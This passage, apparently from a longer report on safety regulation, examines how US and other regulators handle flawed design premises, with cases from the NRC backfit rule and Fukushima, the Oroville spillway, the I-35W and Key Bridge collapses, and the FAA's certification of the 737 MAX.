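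Much therefore depends on where adequate protection ends, but neither Congress nor the NRC has defined it. The NRC argued in its explanation of the 1988 rule in the Federal Register (1988) that a verbal definition would not prevent abuse and that a numerical one was not yet possible. It would rely on engineering judgement case by case, much as judges develop the common law. It presumes that a plant that complies with the regulations is adequately safe. New information can overturn this presumption if it shows an unforeseen hazard, a much greater chance of a known one, or too little safety margin.

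The presumption works well when a plant has departed from sound rules. But when the accepted premise is wrong, the presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts it. The 6-metre wall complies, so anyone who questions that height has to bring evidence strong enough to displace it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists saw this as circular. Two owners had reactor pumps with shafts similar to ones that had shown a high probability of breaking elsewhere, and the group alleged that the backfit rule had kept the NRC from asking those owners for the inspections and analyses that would reveal the risk. The NRC replied that the rule had played no part, since it can demand information under a separate and easier standard, and that the owners had already done or begun the analyses. The reply is persuasive about the NRC's power to demand information, which it used after Fukushima to make every US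 plant re-estimate its flood and earthquake hazards. But the backfit tests still apply when the NRC orders an owner to act on what that information shows.

In its guidance, the NRC defends the backfit process as a source of "order, discipline, and predictability". Without it, individual reviewers could demand expensive changes without explaining them. The backfit rule requires a senior official to approve the analysis and puts the reasons on record. It also accounts for the harm a change could do, since a new valve can stick and a new procedure can confuse operators. The rule did not stop ordinary enforcement. In the first year of the 1985 version, most backfits at individual plants were to bring them into compliance, so they needed no comparison of costs and benefits.

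### What the cost-benefit test assumes

Accepted premises are hard to reopen when the resulting safety upgrades must pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose a reactor accident would do $10 billion of damage and a higher sea wall would cut the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000. On average, the wall would prevent $100,000 of damage a year, or $3 million over the plant's remaining 30 years. If it costs $20 million to build, it fails the test.

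If the flood study was wrong and the accidents that the wall prevents are 100 times as frequent as the engineers assumed, the wall cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000. Over 30 years, it is then worth $300 million, or 15 times its cost.

| Cut in the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident | Value over 30 years, undiscounted | Value discounted at 7 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $3 million | $1.2 million |
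| 1 in 10,000 | $30 million | $12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $300 million | $124 million |

The wall and its price are the same in every row. (Discounting, which counts a dollar of future damage as worth less than a dollar today, makes the wall harder to justify. The NRC commonly shows results at both 7 and 3 per cent.)

Without discounting, the $20 million wall breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance by about 1 in 15,000. The staff therefore have to know whether the true figure is above or below that, and they can't determine this from a century of tide records. The sociologist John Downer has argued more generally that nobody can verify reactor risk figures as small as the ones regulators use. The test works tolerably well for questions such as whether to add a third pump, because engineers have failure records for thousands of similar pumps. It is much weaker when the dispute is about the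 flood estimate, because the disputed estimate is also the main input to the test staff use to decide whether to act on it.

The result also depends on the assumed damage. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. If that figure replaced the assumed $10 billion, the wall in the top row would be worth $57 million and would pass easily.

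NRC staff can make some allowance for underestimated risks. The backfit rule lets them consider any relevant information, and they often repeat a calculation with different accident rates. The rule's adequate protection exception, which requires fixes regardless of cost, is also meant to catch the worst cases. But the judgement about whether protection is adequate also depends on how likely a flood is. If that likelihood is underestimated, a plant can seem safe enough for the NRC to consider cost, and the fix can then seem too expensive.

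### The 1972 exchange over pressure-suppression containment

Regulators were reluctant to reopen accepted designs well before the modern backfit rule. One of the clearest records of this is a September 1972 exchange of memos inside the AEC, the NRC's predecessor.

A reactor's containment is the structure that is supposed to hold in radioactive steam after a pipe breaks. In a conventional dry containment, the steam expands into a very large, strong building. General Electric developed a smaller and cheaper alternative that channels the steam down through pipes into a pool of water, where it condenses and the pressure falls. Westinghouse's version used baskets of ice. Both designs depend on the premise that the steam will go through the water or the ice. If a valve sticks open and steam bypasses the pool, the pressure can rise beyond what the smaller structure can withstand.

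On 20 September Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety official at the AEC, recommended that the agency discourage these designs. He thought their safety disadvantages outweighed their advantages, and he worried about the valves and about hydrogen, which reaches a higher concentration in a small building than in a large one. Under his fairly modest proposal, the AEC would have left existing plants alone and stopped accepting the design in new applications after a grace period of perhaps two years.

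Joseph Hendrie, who helped lead the AEC's technical reviews, answered five days later. Hendrie found the idea attractive in some ways and agreed that dry containments had the advantage of "brute simplicity". But the whole industry, the AEC's staff, and its advisory committee had accepted pressure suppression. Hendrie wrote that reversing that policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". It would call the operating plants into question, make several plants then under review impossible to license, and create "more turmoil than I can stand thinking about".

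The AEC did not adopt the ban. Hendrie became chairman of the NRC in 1977, and the memos became public the following year. They show a regulator who took the engineering objection seriously but rejected the proposal largely because of its effect on plants already built or under review. The memos are not evidence that the containments were unsafe. The NRC reviewed the containments in 1978, after engineers had done a great deal of testing and strengthening, and concluded that they were acceptable.

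The dispute returned in 1987, with the backfit rule in force, when the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that cost considerations were blocking changes that would have made the Mark I, General Electric's oldest containment of this type, less likely to fail after core damage. The NRC answered in the 1988 rule that its staff could legitimately consider cost because the overall risk was not undue, despite "substantial uncertainty" about how the Mark I would perform in such accidents.

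The reactors that melted down at Fukushima had Mark I containments. After days without proper cooling, heat and pressure from the damaged cores made the containments leak, and hydrogen collected in the surrounding buildings and exploded. Hanauer had worried most about a different kind of failure. In 2012 NRC staff proposed that US plants with similar containments install vents with filters, so that operators could release pressure without releasing most of the radioactive material. The filters would cost roughly $16 million a reactor and failed the staff's basic cost-benefit calculation, but the staff recommended them because of the uncertainties and the value of an extra barrier. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but not filters, and two years later they dropped the idea of requiring filters. Sweden, France and Germany had fitted filters to their reactors by the early 1990s.

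### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had calculated a much more accurate tsunami height almost three years before the accident. It had built the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that reached a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. TEPCO cut the site down from a 35-metre bluff to 10 metres to set the reactors on firmer rock and to avoid pumping cooling water so far uphill. In 2002, using a new method from Japan's civil engineering society, the company raised its estimate to 5.7 metres, and in 2009 it raised it again to 6.1 metres.

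Also in 2002, a government panel of seismologists concluded that a great tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast, including the stretch near Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO engineers modelled such an earthquake and calculated that the water would reach 15.7 metres. Their managers considered such an earthquake too speculative to act on immediately. That July they asked the civil engineering society to study the question and built nothing in the meantime.

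The 14-metre tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded ground that was 10 metres above the sea and knocked out most of the generators and switchgear, and three reactor cores melted.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power at the plant. That year Japan adopted new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis, and NISA asked utilities to recheck their existing plants against them. But NISA had no clear legal power to impose new standards on old reactors, so it depended on the companies' cooperation, and TEPCO kept postponing its final report. In 2009 a geologist, Yukinobu Okamura, told a NISA panel that a tsunami in the year 869 had been far larger than TEPCO's assumptions allowed.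 TEPCO then gave NISA an estimate of about 9 metres for a repeat of that tsunami. NISA learned of TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit the plant.

The decision in 2008 was less simple than it can look in hindsight. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 assessment, and the actual earthquake was considerably larger than the one in TEPCO's model. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, reasoning that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out because the real tsunami came from a wider front. One of the four justices dissented, arguing that the government should also have required measures such as watertight buildings. The dissent seems right on the engineering. A company that has calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres can move a generator uphill or fit heavier doors before the seismological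 dispute is settled. NISA let the recheck drag on for years without requiring either a new estimate or temporary protection.

### The American hazard reviews and the 2019 rule

The NRC's task force on the accident concluded that US plants posed no imminent risk but made 12 recommendations. The commissioners acted on several of them in March 2012. One order required every plant to be able to cool its reactors and spent fuel indefinitely without its permanently installed alternating-current power. Utilities responded with a programme called FLEX, which placed portable generators, pumps and hoses at each plant. The NRC deemed the order necessary for adequate protection, so the order did not have to pass the cost test.

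On the same day, the agency told owners to re-estimate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. Many of the results exceeded what the plants had been designed for. In 2019, Bloomberg reporters reviewed the flood submissions and found that 54 of 60 plants faced at least one flood hazard beyond their design basis. The most common was very heavy local rain, which may only mean shallow water around a door for a few hours, but river flooding exceeded the design basis at 25 plants and storm surge exceeded it at 19.

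In 2015 the NRC proposed a permanent rule that would have required plants to protect their new portable equipment against the re-estimated hazards. The staff kept this requirement in the draft they sent to the commissioners in December 2016, but in January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove it. The final rule requires owners to protect the equipment only against natural hazards as severe as those assumed in the plant's original design basis. A plant could therefore store pumps meant for an extreme flood where the newly calculated flood would reach them.

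*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the commission secretary's record of the decision, gives the majority's reasons. Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright held that the 2012 orders were enough for adequate protection. The NRC would still review the new hazard estimates site by site, work that was already largely complete, and could change, suspend or revoke a licence if a particular plant needed it. The majority also removed proposed requirements on staffing, communications, training and drills from the rule and left them in guidance. It applied the backfit tests directly to these items and found no basis for thinking that including them in the rule would substantially increase safety.

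Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. In a letter that the NRC (2019) published, Baran called the decision a "complete U-turn". The commissioners had earlier found, repeatedly and unanimously, that adequate protection required standards reflecting the new hazards. Baran argued that the plant-by-plant reviews were separate from the rule and never meant to replace it, and that the earlier flood estimates, mostly decades old, did not account for climate change. He also noted that no commenter on the proposal, including the industry, had questioned the requirement to protect the equipment. Senators Thomas Carper and Sheldon Whitehouse made similar points in a letter from the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2019).

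The dissent has the better argument about the portable equipment. A pump is useful after a flood only if it survives the flood, and the majority never explained why the original estimate was the right one to protect it against. The majority's strongest point is that most of the industry had already dealt with the new hazards. The senators themselves accepted this, and also that companies had spent several billion dollars on improvements. The NRC expected the final rule to cost about $110,000 per site, because it mostly wrote existing orders into the regulations. So the vote probably removed fewer physical protections in 2019 than the argument suggests, but it did remove the general obligation, and the NRC must now make the case for a change at each plant separately.

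The episode also doesn't fit the idea that regulators prefer plans to engineering. The NRC made the industry recalculate its most basic premises, at considerable expense, and then declined to make the results binding through a general rule. In the same vote, it kept the requirement for portable hardware but declined to require drills, which are purely operational.

### Reopening premises to relax them

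Owners can reopen an accepted premise more easily than the NRC can, because the backfit rule doesn't restrict changes they request. Parts of the July 2026 proposal would widen this difference.

One part would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events for new applicants, and draft guidance would sort them mainly by how often the event that starts the accident is likely to happen. Existing owners could choose to adopt the definitions. The NRC acknowledges that this could remove some events from consideration as "non-credible", except where a regulation specifically covers them. It argues that the traditional list suits large water-cooled reactors and can force designers of other types to study unrealistic accidents. That complaint is fair, but the new thresholds depend on the same kind of frequency estimate that makes the cost-benefit test unreliable for rare floods.

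Another part of the proposal concerns the methods owners use in their safety calculations. An owner now usually needs NRC approval to replace a method described in the plant's safety report, unless the results are conservative or nearly the same or the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. Under the proposal, the NRC could instead approve the owner's programme for checking its models, and the owner could then change methods within that programme without asking each time. The agency points out that modern software is often more realistic than what engineers used in the 1970s, and that the present rule discourages owners from adopting it. But NRC staff would examine how a company validates its models and not necessarily each model, so they might never see an error in a particular calculation.

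The NRC also proposes to revise the 10-mile emergency planning zone. The proposal would generally allow zones of 2 to 10 miles, and zones that end at the site boundary for small reactors, because several decades of research have suggested that the original analysis was too cautious. Existing plants could apply to shrink their zones if state, local and tribal authorities agreed. The NRC may well be right about the research. But it is willing to revisit a 1970s premise for every plant at once when new studies support less protection, whereas in 2019 it preferred to proceed one plant at a time when new studies supported more.

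### Ten-yearly reviews in Europe and backfitting in Japan

European countries reopen these questions on a schedule, so nobody has to prove that a premise is wrong before it is examined. European Union law requires operators to reassess the safety of each nuclear plant at least every ten years, under the regulator's control, and to make reasonably practicable improvements. Britain has a similar system. In a periodic safety review, the operator compares the plant, including its original design and the estimates of floods, earthquakes and other hazards, with current standards and knowledge.

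In France, such a review can lead to design changes. Reactors there have no fixed expiry date, but each needs the regulator's agreement to keep operating after a review every ten years. In 2021 the regulator set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond 40 years, using France's newest reactor design as the benchmark. One required change, which the original designers had not provided for, would let molten fuel spread and cool on the floor beneath the reactor instead of burning through it.

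The reviews have weaknesses, because operators write them, "reasonably practicable" involves a judgement about cost, and the problems they find may go unfixed. Before December 1999, the French utility EDF had concluded that the dyke protecting its Blayais plant, near Bordeaux, was too low, but had put off raising it. That month a storm drove waves over the dyke and flooded rooms containing safety equipment. EDF then raised the defences at Blayais and re-examined flooding at its other plants.

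The United States has no equivalent ten-yearly review. When an owner applies to renew a licence, the NRC reviews how the plant will manage ageing parts, such as brittle metal and worn cables, and generally does not reopen the original design basis. It relies on inspections, reviews of operating experience and its power to order backfits to deal with new knowledge. This can be quicker than waiting for a ten-yearly review, but someone at the agency has to notice the new evidence and decide that it matters. The task force had recommended that owners confirm their flood and earthquake hazards every ten years and address anything new and significant. The NRC chose instead to have its own staff track new information about natural hazards.

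Japan went further than Europe. A 2012 law created a new and more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and gave it the power to apply new standards to existing reactors and to stop those that don't meet them. The standards took effect in July 2013, and every reactor had to pass a new review before it could restart. The authority has since used its power on individual premises. In 2019, after new research on ash deposits from Mount Daisen, it ordered Kansai Electric to revise the depth of volcanic ash that seven of its reactors must withstand, but let them keep running because it saw no imminent danger of an eruption. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai, in the south-west, shut down because its owner had missed the deadline for a backup control facility, which the new standards require in case of a terrorist attack. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart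 because, whatever improvements were made to the plant, it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building.

These powers have been expensive, as American supporters of the backfit rule would predict. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Lawsuits and local opposition caused part of the delay, but owners also had to rebuild sea walls, strengthen pipes and argue for years about faults and ground motion. Some owners permanently closed old reactors that they decided were not worth the money.

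## Dams and bridges inspected for wear but not for design errors

Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest dam in the United States at 770 feet, had outside reviews every five years, twice as often as Europe's reactors do. Since 1965, federal rules have required owners of licensed hydropower dams to hire independent consultants for these complete safety inspections. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the dams, also sends its own inspectors, as does California's dam safety agency. Yet in February 2017, almost 50 years after the dam was completed, its main spillway broke apart at about a third of the flow it had carried 20 years earlier.

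These inspectors focused on concrete, gates and instruments rather than plans, and mostly checked whether anything had got worse since the last visit. In a design review, engineers would go back to the drawings, the calculations and the ground underneath to determine whether the structure was right in the first place. Inspectors looking for wear can repeatedly miss a design error because it looks the same every year.

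### How the Oroville spillway broke

A spillway carries surplus water past a dam. The main spillway at Oroville is a concrete chute 179 feet wide and just over 3,000 feet long, which drops about 500 feet towards the Feather River. The fullest account of its failure comes from the Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of six engineers and geologists. The dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources (DWR), hired them on FERC's orders.

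The chute's floor was a concrete slab designed to be at least 15 inches thick, with clay drainpipes beneath it to collect groundwater. The pipes stuck up into the slab, leaving 7 inches of concrete or less above them, and the slab cracked along them within a month of pouring. Steel anchor bars spaced 10 feet apart reached 5 feet into the ground to hold the slab down. The bars needed solid rock to hold, and the principal designer reportedly assumed they would have it nearly everywhere.

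Geologists had already found rock weathered to a depth of tens of feet, some of it almost to soil. The specifications required the builders to dig out such material and fill the hole with concrete. DWR was worried about the cost and relaxed this requirement during construction. Near the spot where the chute later failed, the builders laid the slab on clayey material and did not lengthen the anchors.

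When the spillway was running, water seeped under the slab through cracks and joints without seals. It could enter faster than the drains removed it, so pressure built up. This pressure is greatest where an edge of concrete sticks up into the flow, because the edge stops the water and turns its motion into pressure that spreads through the crack below. For water of density ρ moving at speed v, this stagnation pressure is ½ρv². At 25 metres a second, a plausible speed on such a steep chute, it is about 310 kilopascals, while a 15-inch slab presses down with only about 9. Even a tenth of that pressure under the slab would be more than three times the slab's weight, so the anchors have to provide most of the force holding it down.

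On the morning of 7 February, while operators were raising the flow to 52,500 cubic feet a second, two DWR workers near the chute heard a bang like an explosion. The forensic team thinks that water pressure lifted a section of slab, possibly a small one, and that the fast water then eroded the soft ground and undermined the sections around it. FERC's panel of outside experts considered it equally plausible that seepage had slowly washed soil from under the slab until part of it sank a few inches, creating an edge for the water to hit (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes*). In both accounts, the slab failed where it rested on soft ground.

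The chute had survived a flow of about 160,000 cubic feet a second in January 1997. The forensic team attributes the difference to some combination of corroded steel, failing patches, spreading voids under the slab and weaker anchors.

DWR closed the gates to examine the damage, then reopened them partway, and the lake kept rising. On 11 February it flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time. This spillway was a concrete weir at the top of a natural hillside, which DWR believed was solid rock under a few feet of soil. The flow peaked at less than 4 per cent of what the spillway was supposed to handle, but it eroded the hill toward the weir so quickly that officials feared the weir would fail and ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate. The weir and the main dam held. Repairs and the emergency response cost about $1.1 billion.

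### Why the reviews missed it

Inspectors often viewed the chute from the deck at its top, where they couldn't see the steep part. But the forensic team doubts that closer or more frequent inspections would have helped, because the warning signs were already familiar. In 1969 engineers noticed large flows from the drains whenever the spillway ran, which they called "mystifying but probably not dangerous as the chute is anchored". They suggested asking the designers about it, but the forensic team found no sign that anyone did. The cracks and drain flows came to be seen as normal. DWR patched the concrete at least five times and treated the work as routine maintenance, so it did not send the 2009 and 2013 repairs to its regulators for approval.

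The consultants' five-yearly reviews were much more substantial, but they concentrated on what had changed since the previous review, and the forensic team found passages that reviewers had copied from one report to the next. The team found no record that anyone had reviewed the slab's design, construction and performance in detail. It compared the chute with 110 others from the same period and found that only about 8 per cent had drains protruding into the slab, and none of those drains protruded as far relative to the slab's thickness. A reviewer who knew spillways might well have noticed the unusual drains on the drawings.

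From 2004 the reviews included a potential failure mode analysis, in which a group of specialists lists the ways a dam could fail and judges which are credible. The 2004 and 2009 groups found nothing of concern at either spillway. The 2014 group essentially described both of the failures that began three years later, but dismissed them because its members believed the rock would not erode and were mainly looking for failures that would release the lake. The forensic team thinks the 2014 group may have been right that a broken chute would not release the lake. Even so, the group's method left out an event serious enough to force a city to evacuate.

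DWR's own files contradicted the belief that the rock was good. A 1962 geology report had described deep, irregular weathering and advised protecting weathered rock wherever erosion would be critical. The final geological report left out the detailed borehole logs and opened with a description of hard, dense, fresh rock, which later readers seem to have taken as complete. When outside groups questioned the emergency spillway during the dam's relicensing, FERC asked DWR to investigate. DWR answered in a 2005 memorandum that the bedrock would not erode, but the borehole logs it attached showed deep weathering at the weir. As far as the forensic team knows, nobody at FERC noticed the conflict. A 2009 DWR study assumed 3 to 4 feet of erodible material, although one of its tables listed weathered material as deep as 36.5 feet.

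The forensic team had the benefit of hindsight, since it knew where the slab had broken, and it spent thousands of hours on the case. DWR engineers and geologists found the problem with the hillside much faster. During the emergency, they went back to the old geological records and within days were arguing strongly against letting water over the emergency spillway. Managers worried about flooding the power station overruled them.

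The forensic team concluded that physical inspections are necessary but can't identify every risk. It recommended periodic reviews by qualified people who work from complete records and do not rely on earlier reviewers. For each part of a dam, they should ask:

- Does it match current design and construction practice?
- If it doesn't, could the difference cause a failure or poor performance?
- If the records are too thin to tell, is the possible risk large enough to justify further study?

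### FERC's own panel and the 2022 rule

FERC's panel criticized the regulator more strongly. Hendron and colleagues found that eight of the consultants' reports, over nearly 45 years, had left significant safety issues unaddressed. Some or all of the consultants had evidently not read the original information on the spillway's geology, and apparently none had compared the design calculations with what was actually built. The stability calculations for the spillway structures were missing, and before 2014 FERC had approved brief summaries in their place. The panel also thought DWR had mistaken compliance with regulations for safety, much as the Kemeny Commission had said of the nuclear industry.

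The 2014 review was better because its consultants asked for the missing calculations. But FERC accepted a schedule that had DWR update its earthquake studies first, so the work was not finished when the chute broke.

FERC rewrote its inspection rules in response. Under FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022), the consultants still report every five years but alternate between two kinds of review. A periodic inspection covers how the dam has performed over the previous five years. A comprehensive assessment, normally due every ten years, adds a detailed review of the design basis, the existing engineering analyses and the construction history, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM20-9*.

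Several requirements for a comprehensive assessment directly address failures at Oroville. Consultants must judge whether each old analysis is accurate and consistent with current practice, and explain why they agree with it. If an analysis is missing, or they disagree with it in any way, they must recommend a new one. They may no longer simply refer to the previous report, and nobody may review their own earlier work on the project. They must also consider what happens if a spillway is blocked, damaged or wrongly operated, and rank the possible failures by likelihood and consequence.

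The owner still chooses and pays the consultants, although FERC must approve the team and can reject people whose earlier reports it has refused. FERC can also waive the risk analysis, lengthen the ten-year interval for low-risk projects, or exempt a project altogether. The periodic inspection is narrower than the one it replaced. The deadline for a project's first comprehensive assessment is the end of 2038, almost 22 years after the evacuation.

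Dam owners complained about the cost. A trade group said a risk analysis could cost more than FERC had estimated, and Alaskan owners said FERC had overlooked the cost of flying teams to remote sites. FERC replied that the costs of nearly 30 trial analyses had matched its estimates. It estimated that the new consultants' reviews would add about $375,000 a year in outside fees across roughly 750 facilities.

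By April 2025, owners had completed more than 60 of the new risk analyses and submitted more than 50 comprehensive assessments, according to *FERC updates, supplemental guidance, and lessons learned regarding PFMAs and L2RAs* (2025), a training page from the United States Society on Dams. That is about one facility in 15. The counts don't include how many wrong premises the consultants found, which would be a better test of the rule. The rule also covers only dams under FERC. State agencies regulate the vast majority of American dams, and in 2018 the forensic team reported that most of these agencies still built their programmes around physical inspections.

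### The I-35W bridge

After the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people, the US Congress ordered national inspection standards. Inspectors now check most US bridges every two years. Minnesota inspected the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis every year, but it collapsed during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145.

The bridge was a steel truss, a framework of beams held together at each joint by a pair of flat steel sheets called gusset plates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found in 2008 that the plates at several joints were about half as thick as they should have been, including the first to fail, which were half an inch thick. Investigators found no sign that the design firm had done the proper calculations for these plates in the 1960s. Neither the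 firm's checkers nor the state and federal officials who reviewed the design had noticed the error.

Engineers had further chances to find the error when they calculated how much weight the bridge could carry, which is called a load rating. Minnesota rated the bridge again when it added concrete to the deck and, later, heavier barriers. But load ratings covered the beams and left out the gusset plates. Standard practice was to design a joint to be stronger than the beams it connects, so engineers presumed that the beams would always fail first. This saved a lot of work and was correct for most bridges, but it meant that a load rating could not detect when a designer had failed to follow the practice.

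On the day of the collapse, a repair crew had nearly 300 tons of sand, gravel, water and equipment on the deck, close to the weakest joints. The bridge had a poor inspection record, with rust and cracks that had worried the state for years, but the NTSB concluded that these had not caused the collapse. Better inspection might still have helped, because photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that some of the undersized plates had already bowed. A state inspector who had noticed the bowing thought it resulted from the original construction, and told investigators that inspections were meant to find deterioration and didn't record design problems.

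Gusset plates on an interstate bridge in Ohio buckled in 1996, but the Federal Highway Administration did not advise states to check the plates when rating such bridges until after the Minneapolis collapse. Minnesota closed a similar bridge in St Cloud in 2008 after finding bent plates.

### The Key Bridge

The Minneapolis design was wrong from the start, but the design of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which opened in 1977, relied on a premise that became less true as ships grew. In 1980 a 390-foot cargo ship drifted into one of the bridge's piers and did only minor damage. On 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, a 984-foot container ship, lost power and hit a pier. The main spans fell within seconds, killing six members of a road crew. Inspectors had found the bridge in acceptable condition, but its condition had almost nothing to do with the collapse.

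Engineers had known how to estimate this risk since 1991. The national association of state highway officials, AASHTO, published a method that year, prompted by a 1980 ship collision in Florida that brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge and killed 35 people. It estimates the annual frequency of collapse, AF, as

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships that pass in a year. PA is the chance that a ship goes off course through a breakdown or a mistake, PG the chance that a ship off course hits the pier, and PC the chance that the hit brings the bridge down. PF adjusts for protection around the pier, from 1 for none to 0 for complete protection. Engineers repeat the calculation for each pier and each class of ship, then add up the results. For a bridge that a region can't do without, the total should not exceed 0.0001 collapses a year, or one in 10,000 years.

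Suppose 1,000 large ships a year pass an unprotected pier. About 6 in 100,000 go off course, 20 per cent of those hit the pier, and 30 per cent of the hits destroy the bridge. The annual frequency of collapse (AF) is then 1,000 × 0.00006 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.0036, where the final 1 means the pier has no protection. This is 36 times the limit. Barriers that stop 98 per cent of the ships that would otherwise hit the pier would bring AF within the limit, at 0.000072.

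The federal government has required this kind of assessment for new bridges since 1994 but not for older ones, although AASHTO recommended it for both. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, had never done it. The NTSB did the calculation after the collapse and reported in March 2025 that the risk had been almost 30 times the limit, or roughly one collapse in 350 years. The inputs are uncertain, particularly the chance that a ship goes off course, but that uncertainty is much less likely to explain a result of 30 times the limit than a result of twice the limit.

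Maryland replied that the federal government had approved the bridge, that the bridge complied with its permits, and that the *Dali*'s owner and operator were to blame. The NTSB traced the loss of power to a loose wire on the ship, but it also listed the bridge's lack of protection as a contributing cause and said the state could have addressed this if it had done the assessment.

The NTSB identified 68 other bridges in 19 states that were built before 1991, cross waterways used by ocean-going ships and had no current assessment. It urged their 30 owners to do the calculation and to plan protection if the result was too high, but it cannot compel them. Maryland then assessed the Chesapeake Bay Bridge, found it above the limit and began planning to protect its piers. The owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge had already started a $93 million project before the Baltimore collapse to put eight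 large stone-filled barriers around its towers. In November 2025 Maryland estimated that replacing the Key Bridge would cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

### Choosing which designs to review

The usual objection to reviewing the design of every old structure is cost. The United States has about 620,000 road bridges and more than 90,000 dams. If each review cost $50,000, reviewing the bridges alone would cost $31 billion, more than the $27.5 billion that Congress gave the main bridge repair programme in the 2021 infrastructure law. Specialists are also scarce. The forensic team thought that probably no true spillway expert had ever had a significant role at Oroville.

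The money for design reviews might also do more good if spent on repairs, because wear destroys bridges too. The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed in 2022 after inspectors had reported its corrosion for years and the city had failed to act. A design review would have been the wrong remedy. Many old structures also differ from current standards without being dangerous, so reviews would produce a long list of differences that somebody would have to assess.

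This is a good argument against reviewing everything in equal depth, but it doesn't justify skipping the calculations that would have mattered at these three sites. Applying the ship-collision formula takes traffic records and some engineering time, and the NTSB's list covers only about one US bridge in 9,000. Checking gusset plates takes longer, but engineers can start with bridges where the failure of one joint would bring down the whole span.

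The number of people at risk is an obvious basis for choosing which structures to review, and FERC already uses it to decide which dams need consultants. Other good reasons for a review are a change in the loads a structure must bear, such as extra concrete on a bridge deck or bigger ships passing underneath, missing calculations, and unexplained behaviour like the drain flows at Oroville. After a failure, a regulator can also look for the same feature elsewhere, as FERC and California did when they ordered reviews of other concrete spillway chutes. The forensic team supported those reviews but warned that the next failure could involve a different part of a dam.

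To catch problems that nobody thought to look for, Hendron and colleagues suggested that FERC pick five to ten high-hazard dams each year whose consultants had just finished their reports. A board of senior engineers would then re-examine the geology, calculations and construction records. With about 750 facilities, most would go unchecked for decades, but consultants would know that someone might compare their description of the rock with the original borehole logs.

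## Aircraft and medical devices: delegated review and approval by comparison

The owner of Oroville Dam paid the consultants who inspected it, but the regulator decided whether to accept their reports. In US aviation, a manufacturer's employees can approve parts of a design on the government's behalf. Because review is delegated, an engineering premise can pass a full design review without the regulator testing it. This can also happen when an agency approves a product because it resembles an older one. The Boeing 737 MAX went through both kinds of approval before two crashes killed 346 people.

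### Hazard classes and the company's own reviewers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and classifies each failure by how severe its effects would be. Failures in the more severe classes must be rarer.

| Class | Typical result | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
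|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, reduced safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure must also never follow from a single fault, so the designers have to provide a backup. (Nobody can test a part for a billion hours. As Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains, engineers reach such figures by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts.)

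The choice of class therefore determines much of the later review. That choice often depends on how the pilots will respond, because a fault that would destroy the aircraft if left alone may be classed as only major if the crew can correct it in a few seconds.

US law lets the FAA delegate to qualified private individuals the examination and testing needed for a certificate. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the organisation that did this for the FAA, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated about 40 per cent of the certification plans, the documents that set out how a company will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The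 Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

### The four-second premise

The MAX is a 737 with larger engines in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this change led Boeing to add software called MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

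The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that one failed, MCAS could push the nose down when it should not. Boeing relied on the pilots to correct this, assuming they would recognise the problem in about 1 second, react within another 3, and use the trim switches on the control column to bring the stabiliser back.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traced the 4 seconds to FAA guidance for test flights, in which the agency told test pilots to wait 3 seconds after recognising a fault before correcting it. The 3 seconds dated from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had turned this instruction into a design assumption about airline pilots, who, unlike test pilots, don't know which fault is coming. The review team, which included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign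 aviation authorities, found no studies to support the figure. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. But the FAA required a manufacturer to justify the recognition time it assumed only if that time was shorter than 1 second.

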